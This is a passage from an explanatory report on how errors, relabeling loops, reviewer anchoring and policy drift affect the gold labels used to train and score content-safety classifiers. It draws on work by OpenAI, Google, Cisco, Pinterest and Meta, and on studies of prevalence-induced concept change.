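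A score of 52.2% can occur even when far fewer than half of the individual labels are wrong, because an item counts as correct only if the labels match on every policy. If a model matches the gold labels 95% of the time on each of ten policies, and its mismatches are independent, it matches all ten on 0.95¹⁰ of the items, or about 60%. The score would be 95% if the mismatches all fell on the same items, and 50% if no two fell on the same item.

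OpenAI doesn't report how many policies it used or how the models did on each. If mismatches were independent across policies, a score of 52.2% would correspond to about 88% accuracy per policy with five policies, and 97% with 20. The score is useful for comparing models on this test, but it can't be compared with an ordinary accuracy figure.

Errors in the gold labels add up across policies. If the labels for each of ten policies were wrong on 1% of items, independently, a perfect model would match all ten labels on only about 90% of items.

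### Random and systematic errors in training labels

Label errors affect both what a classifier learns and how it scores. Random errors, such as slips by a tired reviewer, occur on all kinds of items. Systematic errors are concentrated in a particular kind, such as medical images, and usually give those items the same wrong label.

A classifier can learn a policy quite well from labels with random errors. Suppose reviewers label 10% of items wrongly at random. Among posts that clearly threaten violence, 90% will still have the right label, so the classifier can learn that such posts are violations. With enough examples, the score it learns to give is

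learned score = e + (1 − 2e)q

where q is the probability it would have learned from perfect labels. An obvious violation gets 0.9 instead of 1, and an obviously acceptable item gets 0.1 instead of 0. The order of the items stays the same, and so does the verdict at a threshold of 0.5. At a threshold of 0.95, though, the classifier would never flag anything.

Random errors can also be lopsided. If reviewers miss 60% of violations at random but never flag an acceptable item, a classifier trained on their labels will give even an obvious violation a score of only 0.4. Lowering the threshold fixes this, but the classifier still needs more examples to learn the same pattern.

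Neither changing the threshold nor adding labels from the same reviewers corrects systematic errors. If reviewers label nearly all medical images as violations, a classifier trained on their labels gives those images the same high scores as real violations, and no threshold separates the two. More labels from these reviewers only reinforce the error.

Mixing labels from several people can help if each has a different bias. In *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008) trained a simple program to rate the emotions in news headlines. On five of seven scales, it did better when trained on one set of non-expert labels than on one expert's labels. The researchers suggest that the expert's bias affected the whole training set, while the non-expert labels came from several people whose biases partly canceled out. However, the training set had only 100 headlines, and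 raters had no detailed policy to follow.

### Estimating the right labels from several labelers

If experts are too expensive, statistics can sometimes estimate both the right labels and each labeler's error rates. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed the standard method for patient records, where the true answer was unavailable. For safety labels it would work like this:

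1. Start with a provisional label for each item, such as the majority vote.
2. Use the provisional labels to estimate how often each labeler catches violations and how often they flag acceptable items.
3. Use those rates, and the estimated prevalence, to calculate the probability that each item is a violation.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, using the new probabilities as the provisional labels, until the numbers stop changing.

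In step 3, a careful labeler's vote counts for more than a careless one's. Suppose 10% of items are violations. Ana catches 90% of violations and flags 1% of acceptable items, while Ben and Carl each catch 60% and flag 20%. Ana flags an item and the other two pass it. The odds of a violation start at 1 to 9. Ana's flag multiplies them by 90, because she is 90 times as likely to flag a violation as an acceptable item. Ben's and Carl's votes each halve the odds, because each of them passes 40% of violations and 80% of acceptable items. The final odds are 2.5 to 1, a probability of 71%, so the method labels the item a violation, although two of the three labelers passed it.

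It may seem impossible to learn anyone's accuracy without knowing the right answers, but patterns of agreement contain the information. Suppose three labelers are each equally accurate on violations and acceptable items, and their errors are independent. For labelers 1 and 2, with accuracies a₁ and a₂ and a rate of agreement c₁₂, the accuracy formula can be rewritten as

2c₁₂ − 1 = (2a₁ − 1)(2a₂ − 1)

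Three labelers form three pairs, which gives three equations for three unknown accuracies. If labelers 1 and 2 agree on 86% of items, 1 and 3 on 77%, and 2 and 3 on 74%, and all three do better than chance, their accuracies must be 95%, 90% and 80%. Three informative labelers are still enough in the more general case described in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026), where a labeler's error rate can differ between violations and acceptable items.

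Snow and colleagues measured workers' error rates on a small number of expert-labeled examples and used those rates to weight their votes. Weighted voting was on average 4.0 percentage points more accurate than simple voting on a task about whether one sentence follows from another, and 3.4 points more accurate on a task about the order of events. When workers rated emotions, the average of four non-experts' ratings agreed with the experts about as well as a single expert's did, although for fear even ten non-experts agreed less well. In another task, nine of ten workers rejected a gold label that turned out to be wrong.

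All of this assumes that, once the true label is fixed, one labeler's answer gives no further information about another's. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) calls this the key assumption of the Dawid–Skene model. It fails when labelers share a misreading, or when items are so hard that everyone tends to get them wrong.

Shared errors can make the best labeler look like the worst. Suppose labeler 1 is right on 95% of items and labelers 2 and 3 are right on 90% each, but labelers 2 and 3 are both wrong on the same 8% of items. They agree with each other on 96% of items, and each agrees with labeler 1 on 86%. The three equations then give an accuracy of about 88% for labeler 1 and 98% for the other two.

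Language models are risky labelers for this reason. In Hossain and colleagues' main test, ten sets of votes from five small models had an average error correlation of 0.21. A standard formula gives the effective number of independent voters as 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21), or about 3.5.

The method also assumes that every item has one true label. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) applied it to samples of the ratings in DICES, the chatbot conversations on which raters were often divided. Because of this assumption, the method gave one answer a probability above 99% in 98% of cases on the set of 350 conversations, despite the raters' disagreement.

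A group of raters can be consistent and still measure something other than what the developer wants. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared a language model's ratings of 1,600 summaries with those of three experts and five crowd workers. The correlations were 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts but only 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowd workers. Both groups' combined ratings were reliable, so correcting for random noise did not reveal that the groups were using different standards.

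The statistical estimate can still be better than trusting one imperfect source. *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, a simulation study of medical tests, found that wrongly assuming independence biased the estimates, but it confirmed earlier findings that even the biased estimates were much better than treating one imperfect test as the truth.

Tian and colleagues knew of this statistical work, but chose to have Pinterest's experts set the gold labels instead of estimating them from reviewers' votes. As a compromise, Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted labels to measure each labeler's accuracy and reveal shared mistakes. That set needs to include some items on which all the labelers agreed. If they all share a misreading that affects 8% of items, an expert who checks only disputed items will find none of those mistakes,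 while one who checks 200 random items will come across about 16.

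## How repeated relabeling improves labels, and how it can mislead

Checking disputed items is the quickest way to find mistakes, though experts who check only those items miss the mistakes that all the labels share. Suppose a gold set of 1,000 items has 100 wrong labels, and a model is wrong on 80 items, including 40 of those 100. The model and the gold set then disagree on 100 items, and the gold label is wrong on 60 of them. They agree on the other 900, where only 40 gold labels are wrong. A disputed item is therefore more than 13 times as likely as an agreed one to have a wrong gold label.

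Many teams take advantage of this by relabeling in rounds. A model labels some items, people examine the disagreements and make corrections, and the model labels again. OpenAI, Google and Cisco have each described this process. OpenAI and Cisco use the disagreements mainly to rewrite the policy, while Google uses them to choose new training examples.

### OpenAI's loop for clarifying a policy

OpenAI's *Using GPT‑4 for content moderation* (2023) describes an early version:

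1. Policy experts write a policy, pick a small number of examples and label them.
2. GPT-4 reads the policy and labels the same examples without seeing the experts' answers.
3. The experts study the items with different labels. They ask GPT-4 to explain its choices, look for ambiguous definitions and clarify the policy.
4. GPT-4 labels the examples again under the new wording, and the experts repeat the process until they are satisfied with the policy.

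OpenAI said this cut the time for a policy change from months to hours. Developers could also use GPT-4's labels to train a much smaller model.

Rewriting the policy is the right response only if the wording was unclear. Suppose a policy bans instructions for picking locks but allows fiction, and GPT-4 flags a burglary scene from a novel. The exception may be badly worded, or GPT-4 may have misapplied a clear one. If instead the experts had labeled the scene a violation and GPT-4 had not flagged it, the experts may have forgotten their own exception. GPT-4's explanation can help them decide which of these happened, but a model's explanation doesn't always reflect how it reached its answer.

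Reusing the same few examples in every round may also lead the experts to wording that works for those examples and fails on others, so they need a separate set of labeled items for a final test. OpenAI warned that GPT-4 could have biases from its training and recommended that people keep checking its output. *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content* (Thomas, Kelley and colleagues, 2024) points out that OpenAI's post gave no experimental details, which makes it hard to judge how much the rounds improved the labels.

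### Google's loop for look-alike items

In August 2025 Google published a loop for ads safety that needs far fewer labels. *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* sets out the steps:

1. A language model labels a large pool of items, for instance as clickbait or benign, with few or no examples to guide it.
2. A program sorts the items with each label into clusters of similar items. Some of the clickbait clusters overlap with benign ones, which means that items that look alike have opposite labels.
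3. Experts label items from these overlaps.
4. Engineers retrain the model on the experts' labels, look for new overlaps and send those to the experts. They track the model's agreement with the experts using Cohen's kappa, and stop when it no longer rises.

Two ads in an overlap may differ in a detail that matters under the policy. If they don't, at least one of their labels is wrong. Either way, the experts' answers on these ads teach the model more about the boundary between allowed and prohibited ads than their answers on another obvious case would.

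Google compared models trained in this way with models trained on about 100,000 labels from crowd workers. The loop used 250 to 450 expert labels, collected over five or six rounds. For a model with 3.25 billion parameters, agreement with the experts was 55% to 65% higher after training with the loop than after training on the crowd labels.

A 60% increase in kappa could be a rise from 0.30 to 0.48, which would still be weak, or from 0.50 to 0.80. The new labels also came from experts and covered more informative items, so the comparison can't show how much a few hundred expert labels on randomly chosen ads would have achieved. The model trained on expert labels also had an advantage on this measure, because the same kind of people labeled its training data and judged it.

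The method is weakest where the model is consistently wrong. If the model labels every ad for a certain legitimate medical device as clickbait, those ads don't overlap with similar ads labeled benign, so the experts never see them.

### Cisco's loop for filling gaps in a policy

*Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (Berlin and Swanda, 2026) describes a relabeling loop for the AI security products of Cisco, a network equipment company. The paper notes that most published definitions of harm are only a sentence or two long, so each model or person fills the gaps differently.

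To measure the effect, they had GPT-5.4 label 392 conversations based on HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, using six definitions of each category: four published by other organizations, a paragraph by Cisco and Cisco's full policy. For non-violent crime, two definitions led to different labels on 209 to 587 of every 1,000 conversations, depending on the pair. The definition for Meta's Llama Guard 3 classifier, for example, includes making unlicensed firearms, while OpenAI's excludes content about obtaining a weapon. A developer who trains a classifier under one definition and tests it under another could therefore count hundreds of labels per 1,000 as errors when the definitions only differ in scope. Labels for hate speech differed much less, on 3 to 20 conversations per 1,000.

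Cisco's full policy for harassment runs to more than 300 lines. It requires a real target, hostile personal intent and targeting behavior, and defines each with inclusions and exclusions. It also includes worked examples and a growing list of rulings on edge cases. To write it, the team merged a short public description, the human reviewers' workbook and the instructions in Cisco's software. These sources sometimes contradicted one another, for instance on whether criticism of a public figure's work counts as harassment, so the team had to choose one answer.

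The loop then improves the text:

1. Models from different companies apply the policy to a few hundred conversations.
2. When they disagree, an AI agent traces the disagreement to a section of the policy and drafts a change.
3. A person accepts, edits or rejects the change.
4. The models label the same conversations again, to check that the change settled the disagreement without creating new ones.

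One such change established that a threat quoted in a news report is not harassing content, and another that a user who asks a chatbot to polish a threat has harmful intent. Models from the same family share biases and may agree on an unclear passage simply because they make the same guess, so Berlin and Swanda use models from several companies.

They tested the result on WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations that they had not used to refine the policy. Each conversation received two labels per category, one for the user's intent and one for harmful content anywhere in the conversation. The table shows how often per 1,000 conversations a second model disagreed with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with the sample weighted to resemble ordinary traffic.

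| Second model | Label | One-paragraph definition | Full policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | Harassment, intent | 22.9 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | Harassment, content | 47.2 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | Harassment, intent | 40.4 | 5.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | Non-violent crime, intent | 10.1 | 1.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Hate speech, content | 2.5 | 1.7 |

The 57-fold fall in the first row is the largest that Berlin and Swanda found. The improvement for hate speech in the last row is too small to distinguish from chance. GPT-5.4 Nano, the smallest of the GPT-5.4 models, often reacted to harmful keywords and overlooked the exclusions that followed.

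The three strongest models still disagreed 191 times across all categories and both labels. Berlin and Swanda checked a random sample of these cases by hand and found that most were ambiguous. The models cited real but different passages of the policy. For instance, a rule against slurs could conflict with an exception for education. In other cases, the models seemed to differ in how readily they attributed bad intent to the user. Under the policy, models should be cautious about flagging, but they can interpret "cautious" differently, and more rulings on individual cases may not fix that.

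### More agreement without more accuracy

In Cisco's figures, models apply the longer policy more consistently, but a narrow policy is easier to apply consistently, and one that banned nothing would produce no disagreement. Berlin and Swanda attribute the improvement to explicit exclusions, such as fiction without a real target and hostility toward an AI. These exclusions remove many doubtful cases from the harassment category. Harassment was already rare, at about nine conversations per 1,000, and in one sample the full policy left only 16 positive cases.

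The first version of the harassment policy shows that a clear rule can still be a bad one. On HarmBench it led to only 1.7% false alarms but missed 65% of the harassment. Seventeen of the 26 misses were requests to make up defamatory stories about named politicians, which were missed because the policy excluded political criticism of public figures. All four human annotators had labeled 23 of the 26 as harassment. If every model had applied the exclusion, the models would have agreed, and there would have been no disagreement to investigate in the loop.

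By version 1.5, the share of missed harassment had fallen to 48% and the false alarm rate to 1.2%. A policy can therefore improve over several revisions and still leave out nearly half of what people consider harassment.

People sometimes find gaps in a policy that models miss. One HarmBench request asked for an article arguing that the Armenian Genocide's death toll was grossly inflated. Only one of the four annotators labeled it hate speech. When Berlin and Swanda examined the disagreement, they found that the policy covered the glorification of hate but not genocide denial. They acknowledge that disagreement between models may not be enough to find rare cases like this.

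### When experts correct only the disagreements

Selective correction creates a different problem when the same labels are used to score a model. In the example at the start of this section, the model's labels differed from the gold labels on 100 of 1,000 items. Suppose experts review those 100 and always choose the right label.

| | Before the review | After the review |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong gold labels | 100 | 40 |
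| Wrong gold labels that match the model's answer | 40 | 40 |
| Model's measured accuracy | 90% | 96% |
| Model's true accuracy | 92% | 92% |

The experts' review fixed 60 of the gold set's 100 errors, but it made the model's score less accurate. The score was two points too low before the review and is four points too high after it, although the model hasn't changed. The model makes the same 40 errors that remain in the gold set, so each of them is scored as a correct answer.

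More rounds with the same model won't help, because the experts have already reviewed the 40 items where it still disagrees with the gold set and confirmed that the model is wrong. If the developers retrain the model on the corrected labels, it may learn to avoid those 40 mistakes while becoming more confident about the 40 mistakes it shares with the gold set. Its measured accuracy could then reach 100% while its true accuracy is 96%.

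The review also favors this model over its competitors. Suppose a second model is also wrong on 80 items and shares 40 errors with the original gold set, none of them among the 40 that the first model shares. Both models have a true accuracy of 92%, and both scored 90% before the review. After experts correct only the first model's disagreements, the first model scores 96% and the second 88%. The second model loses credit for 40 mistakes that matched the old gold labels, and it is still marked wrong on 40 items where it is right and the gold label is wrong.

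If the experts reviewed the disagreements of both models, they would find all 100 wrong gold labels in this example, and both models would score 92%. Real models share more of their errors than these two do, so adding a second model helps less in practice.

Any process in which people review only mismatches has the same weakness, including the binocular labeling behind CoPE. Thomas and colleagues, at Google, propose having a model and a person label the same item, with more people reviewing it only if the model confidently disagrees. This could catch many slips, but if the person and the model make the same mistake, nobody else reviews the item.

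### Auditing the items on which everyone agrees

The remedy is to have experts also check a random sample of the agreed items. In the example, 40 of the 900 agreed items have wrong labels, so an audit of 200 would find about nine. The audit gives an estimate of how many mistakes remain among the other 700 items, but it can't correct them.

It also lets a developer correct the model's score. If the model and the gold set agreed on a share *a* of the items before the review, and the audit finds an error rate *r* among those, then

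true accuracy ≈ a(1 − r) + dw

Here *d* is the share of disputed items, and *w* is the share of disputes in which the experts sided with the model. If the audit finds nine errors in 200 items, *r* is 4.5%, and the estimate is 0.9 × 0.955 + 0.1 × 0.6, or about 92%.

Nine errors among the 200 audited items are consistent with roughly 20 to 75 errors among all 900, which would put the true accuracy between about 88% and 94%. This range rules out the 96% that the model appeared to have. An audit of 20 items would miss every shared error about 40% of the time. Even if an audit of 200 items found no errors, there could still be about 13 among the 900.

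When violations are rare, it is better to sample agreed violations and agreed acceptable items separately. Suppose the model and the gold set agree on 9,900 items and label only 100 of them as violations. A simple random sample of 200 would contain about two of those 100, far too few to reveal a shared tendency to flag medical images.

The auditors, like the original labelers, shouldn't see anyone else's answers. The team should mix agreed and disputed items so that the auditors don't look less carefully at posts that the gold set and the model both approved. The auditors need to know the policy well enough to recognize a common misreading.

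A disagreement-based process can leave most cases without further review. In *Disagreement-Guided Agentic Data Curation for Multimodal Safety*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a system at Google that generates images near the edge of a safety policy and has a classifier and three model raters label them. The classifier and raters agreed on 347 of the 392 proposed cases, and those received no further review. The raters all disagreed with the classifier on seven more. They split on the other 38 and debated them. Three stronger models decided the 11 cases that the debate left unsettled.

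The three raters were separate runs of Gemini 3 Flash, the model that was also the main classifier in the tests. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence that a label is right. Liu, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement reflects the judgment of one family of models.

The disputed cases were still useful as examples. On a public test of images that an earlier Gemini model had gotten wrong, the classifier missed 41% of unsafe images when it had only the policy. Adding four examples to each prompt, drawn from 50 disputed cases, cut the miss rate to 25%. Examples from a pool of 350 images chosen without regard to disagreement cut it to 30%. But the disputed cases barely helped when older models built the collection of examples.

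Disagreement between models was also a weak predictor of which images people find difficult. Two trained experts gave different labels to 24 of 100 images from the disagreement-based process and to 17 of 100 from an ordinary one, a difference that could be due to chance. It matters more for an audit that the experts often disagreed even about images that weren't selected for being disputed.

### Relabeling by a teacher model

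Some developers let a stronger "teacher" model relabel a whole dataset and have people check only a sample of its work. Avinash, Pareek and Hada (*Protect*, 2025) did this for a set of safety classifiers at the company FutureAGI. They combined public and private datasets on toxicity, sexism, privacy and prompt injection (hiding instructions in a text to take control of a model). In an initial check, they found many original labels depended on keywords and ignored the context.

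They then prompted Gemini 2.5 Pro to reason about each item, explain its decision and propose a label. Its proposals differed from about 21% of the existing labels.

| | Text | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Items | 48,218 | 17,004 |
| Proposed changes from acceptable to violation | 341 | 1,353 |
| Proposed changes from violation to acceptable | 9,738 | 2,104 |

Nearly 97% of the changes to text labels were from violation to acceptable. This fits the explanation that the old labels had marked harmless uses of certain words as violations. But a teacher that was more lenient than the datasets' creators would produce the same pattern. The source datasets also had their own definitions, so some changes may have replaced one policy with another instead of correcting a mistake.

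For images, Avinash and colleagues decided to keep every existing violation label and accept only changes from non-violation to violation. This protects against losing real violations, but it also makes violations look more common. Accepting all the teacher's proposals would have reduced the number of images labeled as violations by 751, while the one-way rule could only increase it, by up to 1,353.

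The authors checked samples of the teacher's proposed changes and refined the process over several rounds, but they don't report how many changes they checked or how many were wrong. Checking the changes also can't reveal mistakes in the roughly 79% of labels that the teacher didn't change.

The relabeling appears to have included the test set, because the table's totals equal the combined size of the training and test sets. Protect was therefore both trained on Gemini's labels and scored against them, while its competitors had not been trained on them. Avinash and colleagues left Gemini 2.5 Pro out of the comparison because it had been the teacher, but Protect, as its student, has a similar advantage.

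On prompt injection, Protect was 97.2% accurate, compared with 88.5% for the open classifier WildGuard and 85.5% for GPT-4.1. It may well be the best of the three at this task, but the scores don't show how much of its lead comes from detecting attacks and how much from having learned the teacher's labeling patterns. To find out, the developers could have experts label a random part of the test set without seeing either set of existing labels, then score all the models against the experts' labels. The teacher could still relabel the training data, where a moderate number of mistakes does less harm.

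### Reviewers who see the model's answer

In the examples so far, experts always chose the right label once they looked at an item. In practice, a reviewer who sees a model's answer first may stay close to it, a tendency psychologists call anchoring.

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured the effect in an experiment with 410 crowd workers and more than 7,000 annotations. The workers assigned themes, such as vaccine hesitancy or housing costs, to excerpts from community conversations. Some worked without help, while others saw labels suggested by GPT-4 or Llama 3.1, either as text or already highlighted on the form. Five people labeled each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three of them chose it.

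People who saw the models' suggested labels often accepted them, which significantly changed the overall distribution of labels. When Schroeder and colleagues scored the models against labels from these people, the models appeared to perform significantly better than against labels from unassisted people.

Carelessness doesn't seem to explain this. Workers who saw suggestions failed simple comprehension checks about as often as those who didn't. They were no faster, partly because they also had to rate the suggestions, but most groups felt more confident in their answers. Reviewers asked whether a model's suggestions had helped would probably say yes, whether or not their labels had improved.

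The labelers were crowd workers doing a subjective task, with no written safety policy and often no single right answer. Experts with clear rules may resist bad suggestions more often. The experiment can't show whether the assisted labels were worse, since some of the suggestions may have been good. But it does show that labels made with a model's help are a poor test of that model.

Even modest anchoring could distort a score as much as selective correction does. Suppose a model is wrong on 80 of 1,000 items, and reviewers check all 1,000. They accept half of the model's wrong answers but make no other mistakes. The gold set then has 40 errors, all shared with the model, so the model scores 96% when its true accuracy is 92%. These are the same figures as in the earlier example, where reviewers did not check every item.

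*The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 346 papers on data labeling from 2020 to 2025 and found a broad shift from people creating labels to people checking labels made by a model. It argues that workers are more likely to confirm a plausible suggestion than to make the mental effort to disagree, and that human oversight can become a formality. As datasets grow to millions of items, people can check only a small part of them. The review is openly critical of the practice and doesn't estimate how large the effect is for trained safety reviewers.

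Help from a model can also make reviewers more accurate. In a trial at Google, Thomas and colleagues had a model highlight passages that might break a policy, and human reviewers' precision and recall both rose by 9 to 11 percentage points. The researchers warn that such help could bias people toward the model's verdict. Highlighting a passage may carry less risk than suggesting a label, because the reviewer still has to decide whether the passage breaks the rule, but it could also draw attention away from an exception elsewhere in the text.

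Replacing the human reviewer with a second model doesn't avoid the problem. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) found that models are also influenced by earlier scores they can see. The researchers tested two remedies in one case, an explicit warning and step-by-step reasoning, and neither reduced the effect. This makes it hard to interpret Google's debates between model raters, in which 27 of 38 disagreements ended in unanimous agreement. Some raters may have changed their answers because of a better argument, or only because the others disagreed.

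The safest procedure is for reviewers to record their own label before they see the model's, as the reviewer of the 1,200 AI security incidents did. If a team needs to show suggestions from the start, it can hide them on a random share of items and compare the results. Suppose reviewers agree with the model on 96% of items when they see its answer and on 91% when they don't. The five-point gap is an estimate of how much the suggestions change their labels. The team can use the labels made without suggestions to score the model and keep the rest for training.

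## When the policy or its reading changes

A label that was correct when it was made can go out of date. Suppose reviewers label 2% of posts as adult content in January and 3% in April. The company may have rewritten its policy to prohibit more, reviewers may have started to read the same policy more strictly (interpretation drift), or users may be posting more adult content. The rate rises in all three cases, but the effects on a gold set are different.

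### How old labels go wrong

A policy revision can make existing labels wrong from a known date. One revision at Xiaohongshu changed a fifth of the labels in a set of 50,000 posts, but many revisions change none. *Multilingual Content Moderation* (2023) tracked the rules of Reddit communities every week or two. Many edits changed only punctuation or capital letters, but in a few cases moderators added rules that would affect their decisions.

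A revised policy can also depend on facts that nobody recorded during the original labeling. In March 2026, Meta announced that it would remove content about the QAnon conspiracy movement and the anti-fascist movement Antifa when it appeared with signs of a threat. An old label of "violation" or "acceptable" doesn't show whether a post contained such a sign, so someone has to read the post again.

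Experts' interpretation of a policy can drift while its text stays the same, so no date marks the change. A gold set built over two years may contain nearly identical posts with opposite labels because the experts' reading changed in between. The older labels may be the wrong ones, for example if reviewers only later understood an exception.

When the content shifts, the old labels usually stay correct, but the labeled set no longer covers what people post. Occasionally a label goes out of date too, for example when a hate group adopts an innocent phrase as a code word. An old post with that phrase was acceptable when it appeared, but the same words might break the policy today.

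*No Time Like the Present* (2022), on the moderation of online comments, uses a standard distinction from machine learning that helps here. The share of posts that reviewers label as violations is

share of violations = Σ P(x) × P(violation | x)

where the sum runs over kinds of post, P(x) is how common each kind is, and P(violation | x) is how often reviewers label that kind a violation. A content shift changes P(x). Policy revisions and interpretation drift change P(violation | x). The paper considers a content shift more likely in abusive comments, because the language and the targets of abuse keep changing.

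### Telling the changes apart

A company can separate these effects by having its current reviewers relabel old posts without seeing the old labels. The table continues the adult content example with invented figures.

| Posts | Policy version | Reviewers | Labeled as violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | January | January | 2.0% |
| January | January | April | 2.5% |
| January | April | April | 2.8% |
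| April | April | April | 3.0% |

Only one thing changes from each row to the next. The reviewers' stricter reading accounts for 0.5 points of the rise, the new policy for 0.3 and the content for 0.2.

The estimate for content is the least certain because it compares different posts. With 10,000 posts in each sample, its margin of error is about 0.5 points, so the content may not have changed. Reviewers may find it hard to apply an old policy once they have learned a new one, so it is best to collect the labels in the second row before training anyone on the revision.

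### Pinterest's procedure for a new policy

Pinterest measures the effect of a new policy on its gold set before it changes any reviewer's instructions or any model's prompt. Subject-matter experts relabel the existing set under the new guidelines, and Tian and colleagues keep both labels for every item. They then draw a flow diagram with bands running from the old labels to the new ones. They don't publish the counts behind their diagram, but a set of 1,000 items might look like this:

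| | New label: violation | New label: acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Old label: violation | 460 | 40 |
| Old label: acceptable | 60 | 440 |

The number of violations rises only from 500 to 520, although 100 labels have changed. If the policy team meant only to tighten the rule, the 40 newly acceptable items suggest that the wording has a loophole.

The flow doesn't measure the effect on live traffic, since the gold set deliberately contains many rare and difficult items. The set may also contain few examples of what the new rule covers. Some labels would have changed without a new policy, because experts sometimes contradict themselves. To estimate how many, Pinterest could have the experts relabel 200 random items under the old policy. If 3% of those labels changed, inconsistency might explain about 30 of the 100 changes in the table.

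Pinterest next rescores every labeler, using only the new labels as the standard. The labelers include single reviewers, majority votes of three reviewers, and models with their various prompts. Tian and colleagues argue that this is enough to catch a labeler that has become worse at rules that haven't changed, because its overall score will be lower.

But an overall score may not show such a decline if the labeler has also learned the new rule. Suppose two labelers each get 875 of the 1,000 items right.

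| | Correct on 900 items with unchanged labels | Correct on 100 items with changed labels |
|---|---|---|
| Labeler A | 855 | 20 |
| Labeler B | 785 | 90 |

A is still applying the old policy. B has learned the new rule but makes many more mistakes elsewhere, perhaps by applying it too widely. Scoring the two groups of items separately reveals the difference, and Pinterest already has the labels to do it.

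### Two standing checks

Pinterest also watches for changes between policy revisions. It uses a language model to estimate the prevalence of violations, so a gradual decline in the model's accuracy would distort that estimate without anyone noticing.

Pinterest scores the model on the new items in each version of the gold set to detect changes in content, and on a frozen version to detect technical faults. If the score on the new items drops significantly, Pinterest investigates immediately and may write a new prompt. A change in the score on the frozen set may come from a bug, an altered software component or randomness in the model's output.

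A drop in the model's score on new items has other possible explanations. Pinterest deliberately picks items unlike those already in the set, so they may be harder than ordinary new content. It would be fairer to compare the score with the model's scores on earlier batches that Pinterest chose in the same way. The experts who label the new items may also have changed how they read the policy. The model's score would then drop on new items and stay the same on the frozen set, just as it would if the content had shifted. To rule this out, the experts would have to relabel some old items.

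### When better training raises a public statistic

Meta estimates the prevalence of violating content by labeling samples. *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) reported increases in the prevalence of nudity and sexual activity and of graphic violence on both Facebook and Instagram, and of bullying and harassment on Facebook. Meta attributed the increases "largely" to better reviewer training and improved workflows, which affected how it labeled the samples. *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024) gave a similar reason for a rise in graphic violence on Facebook.

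The next two reports, *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) and the latest *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), give figures for later changes and various explanations.

| Period | Content | Measured prevalence | Meta's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | Nudity, Instagram | 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% | Reviewer training and workflows |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | Graphic violence, Facebook | 0.19–0.20% to 0.15–0.16% | Adjusted detection technology |
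| First half of 2026 | Nudity, Facebook | 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08% | Enforcement with language models |
| First half of 2026 | Graphic violence, Facebook | 0.15–0.16% to 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

Small changes in labeling can greatly change such low figures. For example, the reported prevalence of nudity on Instagram rose from about 0.065% to 0.10%. If the true prevalence was 0.11% throughout, reviewers could have produced this rise by catching 91% of violations instead of 59%, or by wrongly flagging an extra 35 of every 100,000 acceptable posts. Meta's explanation implies that the newer labels are better, but the series alone can't show whether they are.

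The word "largely" also doesn't rule out a real increase in 2025. Meta had taken steps that January to allow more speech and was using its automated systems more selectively, which could have left more violations online. Social Media Today, a trade publication, argued that Meta was choosing to let through content its systems could remove. Meta could estimate how much of the increase was real by having the newly trained reviewers relabel a sample from before the training and publishing the old and new results.

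Without such an overlap, the series is useful mainly for comparing periods with the same policy, training and workflow. It can't show whether Instagram users saw more nudity at the end of 2025 than at the start. Comparisons with 2026 are harder still, because Meta announced in March that it would begin using AI tools to measure prevalence and that its next reports would reflect this. The fall in nudity on Facebook may be real, as Meta believes, but Meta's summary doesn't separate the effect of better enforcement from any effect of the new measuring tools.

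### Do people widen a category when examples become rare?

Removing violations might change how reviewers judge the remaining content. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, tested a general version of this idea in seven experiments.

In the simplest experiment, 21 students saw 1,000 dots, one at a time, in colors from very purple to very blue, and decided whether each was blue. For some students, half the dots came from the blue end of the range throughout. For the others, that share fell from 50% in the first 200 trials to 6% after trial 350. These students began to call dots blue they had earlier called not blue, while the students who saw a stable mix did not.

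The effect persisted when the researchers warned students that blue dots would become rarer, and when the change was sudden. Telling students to be consistent didn't reduce it. Adding a $10 bonus for the five most consistent students made it smaller but didn't remove it. When blue dots became more common instead, students narrowed their idea of blue.

The experiment closest to content review had 84 students act as members of a research ethics board. They read up to 240 short proposals and approved or rejected each one. For half the students, the share of unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4%. These students then rejected more of the ambiguous proposals, such as one to give people a plant that causes itching but present it as a remedy for itching.

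Reviewers face similar conditions when a platform removes most obvious violations before review. They may also practice on a gold set in which half the items are violations, then move to live traffic in which very few are. A policy with words like "graphic" or "suggestive" leaves a range of doubtful cases, like the dots between purple and blue.

But the students had no written policy, and nobody told them whether their answers were right. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) found that feedback reversed the effect. They analyzed 51 people who judged dots both with and without feedback after every answer. As the share of blue dots dropped from 50% to 10%, people called more of the ambiguous dots blue when they got no feedback and fewer when they did.

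The researchers suggest that people without feedback notice they are answering "no" more often and compensate by answering "yes" more. They think people with feedback notice that most of their mistakes are false alarms, and so become more cautious about answering "yes". The same caution appears in searches for rare objects. In an earlier experiment that Lyu and colleagues cite, people checking simulated airport X-rays missed many more guns and knives when only 2% of bags contained one than when half did. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, a meta-analysis of visual search, found that people's thresholds shifted more when the difference in prevalence was larger and when they received feedback.

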